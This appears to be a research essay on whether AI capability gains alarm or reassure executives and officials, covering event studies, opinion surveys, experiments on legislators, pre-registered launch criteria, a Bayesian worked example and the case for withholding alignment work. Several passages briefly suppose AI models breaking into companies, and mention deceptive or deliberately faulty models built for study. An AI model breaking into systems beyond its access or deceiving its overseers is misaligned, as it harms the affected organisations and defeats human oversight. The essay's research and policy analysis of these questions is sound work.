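An event study compares what happened just after an event with what would probably have happened otherwise. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies the method to 29 model releases by leading developers and 36 by others. Before each release, it ranks American companies by how closely their shares had been moving with AI over the previous 13 weeks. It then compares the returns of the top-ranked and bottom-ranked companies over a few days around the release, after subtracting what general market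 movements would predict.

Companies with more exposure to AI did better in those few days. This fits the view that capability progress attracts money, but it measures investors' reactions, not decisions to launch. The market may also react before the official date, so it helps that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) tracks returns from 15 days before a release.

Researchers could study public alarm in the same way if they had daily opinion data. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated survey that asks 11 new American adults a day whether they support further AI development. By the end of May 2026, it had 8,551 respondents. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates, from spring 2024, to 0.46 in the last 30.

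Support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025 and then fell by about 0.98 points a year. A simple alarm hypothesis does not easily explain the first year, when models improved quickly and people became keener on AI. The estimated turning point has a standard error of 19 days, so it could plausibly lie anywhere within about two and a half months, which is too long a period to identify a single cause.

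Eleven respondents a day are also too few to detect most reactions to a single event. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is a guess, comparing the week before an event with the week after could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.55 points or more, which is as large as the whole decline over two years. With ten times as many respondents, the survey could detect a shift of about 0.17 points, and it would cost around $16,000 a year at the prices Jones reports.

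### Comparing companies that learn at different times

Launch decisions are harder to study than opinions because there are few companies and each launches only a few models a year. One solution is to compare companies that receive the same safety result at different times.

Suppose a research institute gives a new monitoring method to company A in March and to company B in September. By September, A's typical time from training to release has fallen from 60 days to 40, and B's from 60 to 55. B didn't have the method yet, so something else probably caused its five-day drop, and the method explains about 15 days of A's 20-day drop.

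Rivalry can spoil this comparison. B may have hurried because A did, in which case the method's full effect is larger than 15 days. With only half a dozen leading companies, one unusual product could also change the result.

Some differences in access may arise anyway. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers whose findings could help both safety and capabilities might share them only with people working on safeguards. An institute could also draw lots to decide which company gets a result first, so that it doesn't favour the most careful one. But it should not delay a method that clearly protects people just to learn how executives react. A report on an existing model would suit such an experiment better if the report's practical value is still uncertain.

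### Experiments on officials

Survey experiments can separate capability from misbehaviour because the researchers write the scenarios. Each official could read one of 12 versions of a scenario about a new model. The versions would vary in whether the model is much more capable than its predecessors or about equal to them, whether it has broken into a company, and whether it comes with no safety result, a weak one or a strong one. The official would then decide whether to allow the model's release and whether to support a binding rule.

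*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a small experiment of this sort, in which AI researchers imagined working at a technology company whose largest model they believed to have subjective experience. About 54 percent supported the project when told nothing more. Support was about 56 percent among those told that the company had safeguards to make the model less likely to suffer, and about 22 percent among those told that it had none.

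The safeguards reassured hardly anyone, while learning that there were none alarmed many. The researchers may have assumed that a company would have safeguards unless told otherwise. If executives and officials assume the same, they are complacent before any safety work is done, and a large gap between capabilities and safety will alarm them only if someone points it out. However, the experiment was about harm to the AI, and people may respond differently to a danger to themselves.

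Bad news about AI can also increase support for limits even when AI has gained no new capability. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), members of the public who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns became more willing to stop AI development. The public is much easier to recruit for studies than officials are. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences about AI rules, has 14,239 observations, while Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* has survey answers from 129 state legislators.

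An experiment that split 129 legislators into two equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more. With the 504 officials in the second survey by Hatz and colleagues, it could detect differences of about 9 points. But more than half of those officials thought they were unlikely to make AI-related decisions in the next few years, so their answers might still be a poor guide to what members of Congress would do.

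Field experiments can reach more legislators. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in late 2021 in which the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. Some received a story about AI, such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, some received expert information, and others received only information about the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with information about the think tank, and worked at least as well as expert information.

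"Engagement" here means that a legislator clicked on a link, or registered for or attended an online seminar. Those actions are very different from voting for a law, so an experiment on alarm should track what legislators do about real bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which state legislators received research on pending proposals. A similar study could send one group an account of a new capability and another group a company's safety result, then compare which amendments they support. Both accounts would have to be true so that the experiment did not deceive legislators while they were making laws.

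### Launch criteria registered in advance

A company's explanation for a launch is more credible if it made its plans known beforehand. Before training a model, it could give an outside auditor a sealed document containing:

- the planned launch date and who would get access;
- the safety tests, with the score needed to pass each one;
- the findings that would make it delay the launch or bring it forward.

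After the launch, the auditor would publish the document and every change the company had made to it. If the company failed its own test but launched anyway the week after a rival did, the likely explanation would be money and rivalry. If the company passed every test but held the model back because it was more capable than expected, that would be good evidence of alarm. If the company moved the launch earlier after a weak test result, with no rival product expected, that would suggest complacency.

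The seal would protect commercial plans, but it wouldn't stop a company from choosing easy tests, so the auditor should help choose them. A simpler proposal for AI alignment projects is to interview their staff confidentially and publish only a few yes-or-no answers. One question is whether the organisation has ever curtailed a project because it might do harm. A "yes" would show that the organisation's safety process can stop something, without revealing what the project was.

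### A worked update

Until such studies exist, people can use Bayes' rule to avoid reading too much into each event. They multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the event would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

This example uses invented likelihoods and starts with three equally likely hypotheses: a high ratio alarms decision-makers, it makes them complacent, or money and rivalry dominate their decisions. A company first pauses briefly and restarts with new safeguards, which has a likelihood of 0.4 under alarm, 0.4 under complacency and 0.2 under money and rivalry. It then brings a launch forward after a safety result, which has a likelihood of 0.1 under alarm, 0.6 under complacency and 0.3 under money and rivalry.

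| | Alarm | Complacency | Money and rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the pause and restart | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| After the early launch | 12% | 71% | 18% |

The pause makes money and rivalry less likely but says nothing about whether alarm or complacency is stronger. The launch is what separates them.

The answer would change if a rival had released a similar model the week before the launch. An early launch might then have a likelihood of 0.3 under complacency and 0.6 under money and rivalry. The final probabilities would be 14, 43 and 43 percent, so an observer who overlooked the rival would be much too confident about complacency.

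One clear piece of evidence can also undo a strong conclusion. Suppose that after the early launch, the company delays a much more capable model although nothing has gone wrong, and that this has a likelihood of 0.6 under alarm and 0.1 under each of the other explanations. Alarm and complacency would be level again at 44 percent. Anthropic's delay in November would be roughly this kind of evidence if the company's own account of it were complete, but Anthropic also had trade secrets and a reputation to protect. Those motives make the delay more likely under money and rivalry, so it should change the probabilities less.

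Observers should not count the same evidence twice, either. Three pauses by one company after similar break-ins may all reflect one policy on repairs.

### Choices that depend on the answer, and choices that don't

The table compares five things people could do now.

| Option | If alarm dominates | If complacency dominates | If money and rivalry dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate capabilities and publish the results | Officials notice the danger earlier | Officials have facts to set against safety claims | Regulators know which systems need rules |
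| Have outsiders audit companies | Officials can see how far safety lags | Weak safety claims are easier to expose | Courts and regulators get evidence they can use |
| Do alignment work aimed at stronger systems | Researchers make use of the time that caution gains | Confidence is less likely to go out of date | Systems become safer and deployment hardly changes |
| Accelerate capabilities to cause alarm | May help, if caution gains more time than the acceleration loses | Adds danger without adding caution | Speeds up the race |
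| Withhold alignment work | Removes protection from people who are already careful | May delay a dangerous release | Removes protection and leaves deployment as it was |

Evaluations, audits and alignment work for stronger systems look worthwhile under all three hypotheses, so their value doesn't depend on predicting how executives feel. They can still go wrong, for instance if an evaluation attracts investors or a company chooses a lenient auditor.

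Accelerating capabilities helps only if alarm dominates, and even then only if the alarm is strong enough. It also conflicts with the candour that Bostrom and Häggström wanted to preserve. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that far more people have a reason to invent justifications for capabilities work than have time to refute them. (Conjecture is an AI company in London.)

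A narrower proposal is to accelerate only the abilities that AI systems need for alignment research, such as reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check. But capabilities research needs much the same abilities. Someone who thinks accelerating them would be easy and important for safety can't reasonably assume that companies would gain nothing from it.

The first three options are the obvious place for a funder to start. Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risks more than it makes products useful, since companies already have good reasons to pay for useful products. Their examples include detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems and building small models with dangerous faults to study them. They also want applicants to explain exactly how a project would reduce risk, and critics to challenge the explanation.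 Funders could also pay for the studies above, because a larger daily survey would cost less than one researcher's salary.

A company can limit its own complacency by deciding, before it sees a safety result, how far it may expand a release. The rule is useful even to a company that trusts its own judgment, because it would still apply when a rival's launch put the company under pressure not to wait.

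### Whether researchers should hold back alignment work

Some researchers who worry about AI already withhold part of their work. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, decided not to publish most of its new research by default. The usual concern is that alignment findings will also help people build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues mention a method for handling longer texts that its developers said "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. But Guest and colleagues expect such effects to be small overall, because so many people are already trying to improve capabilities directly.

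*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) makes the main case against holding back. It distinguishes individual withdrawal from government limits and from pauses agreed between companies. A government can restrict everyone, but individual withdrawal affects only people who already worry about the risk, so it can slow AI a little but never stop it.

When alignment researchers stop work, alignment can lose far more than capabilities work does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, and that an alignment researcher speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does. If 100 alignment researchers stop work, alignment loses a third of its staff, while capabilities work slows by about 0.1 percent. The ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers rises from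 about 33 to 50.

The same essay lists drawbacks that a headcount leaves out. Researchers who keep secrets can't correct or build on one another's work, and the people building the strongest systems never see it. Someone who had worked on MIRI's approach from the inside later judged the organisation to have been too cautious even about talking to other alignment researchers. Officials may also take warnings less seriously if worried people leave AI research, since warnings from leading AI researchers carry weight. A critic replied that the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are credible partly because they don't work for the top companies. That is a good argument against relying on company staff to give warnings, but both men earned their reputations by publishing AI research.

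The essay is less convincing when it treats nearly all withdrawal as a mistake. Its author doesn't expect alignment to be very hard and thinks the main danger is that careless people will build superintelligence. Someone who expects alignment to take decades has more reason to value a small delay. In the comments, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that most of the drawbacks were real but argued for deciding case by case. He described an idea that would help people build AGI and that they were bound to discover eventually. A researcher can keep such an idea private until someone else publishes it, then publish the safety work that depends on it. Waiting does little harm in that case, but a test for deception is useful as soon as companies have it.

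Complacency is a different reason to withhold safety work, because it concerns how decision-makers react to the work rather than what engineers learn from it. Suppose a method would halve a 10 percent chance of harm. If deployment stays the same whether or not the method is released, withholding it raises expected harm from 0.05 to 0.10. If releasing the method would triple deployment, withholding it lowers expected harm from 0.15 to 0.10. The gain and the loss are equal, so withholding lowers expected harm overall only if the second case is more than 50 percent likely.

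The 71 percent in the worked update is the probability that decision-makers become complacent, not that they at least double their deployment. If they became complacent but less than doubled it, the method would still reduce harm. Withholding the method also has to make them less confident. In the experiment on AI researchers, people who heard nothing about safeguards were almost as supportive as people who heard that safeguards existed. A researcher who quietly stops work may therefore remove the protection without reducing confidence. Announcing that a problem is unsolved seems more likely to make people careful.

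Wei Dai's argument about visible and hidden safety problems leads to similar advice. He thinks making a hidden problem visible to leaders is almost as good as solving it. He also says that work on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand it, so researchers should then be ready to move on. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he suggests a broader message, that leaders should expect important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. This is probably true, but specific examples would be more useful, because the general warning applies to every powerful system and gives a leader no reason to hold back one model and release another.

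A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders wait even when they can see a problem, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon had presumably negotiated the contract before the incident, so the case doesn't show that officials ignored it, only that an embarrassing failure need not stop a deal.

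There is also a case for some work on visible problems. According to Dai, Christiano argues that researchers may have to align present models before they can learn to align stronger ones. Researchers can choose problems that will matter more as systems improve and say plainly where a method is likely to fail. For most alignment researchers, changing research topics or explaining the limits of a result is a better response to complacency than keeping the result secret.

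Several findings would justify a different choice:

- Withholding would look better if companies that received safety results late also launched later, and the delay prevented more harm than the results would have.
- Accelerating capabilities would look better if officials who saw a harmless demonstration passed binding rules before investors had sped up development much further.
- Publishing evaluations would look worse if they attracted money to dangerous abilities without making officials or companies more careful.
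- Audits would look worse if legislators treated them as a reason to drop a stronger law that they were otherwise likely to pass.
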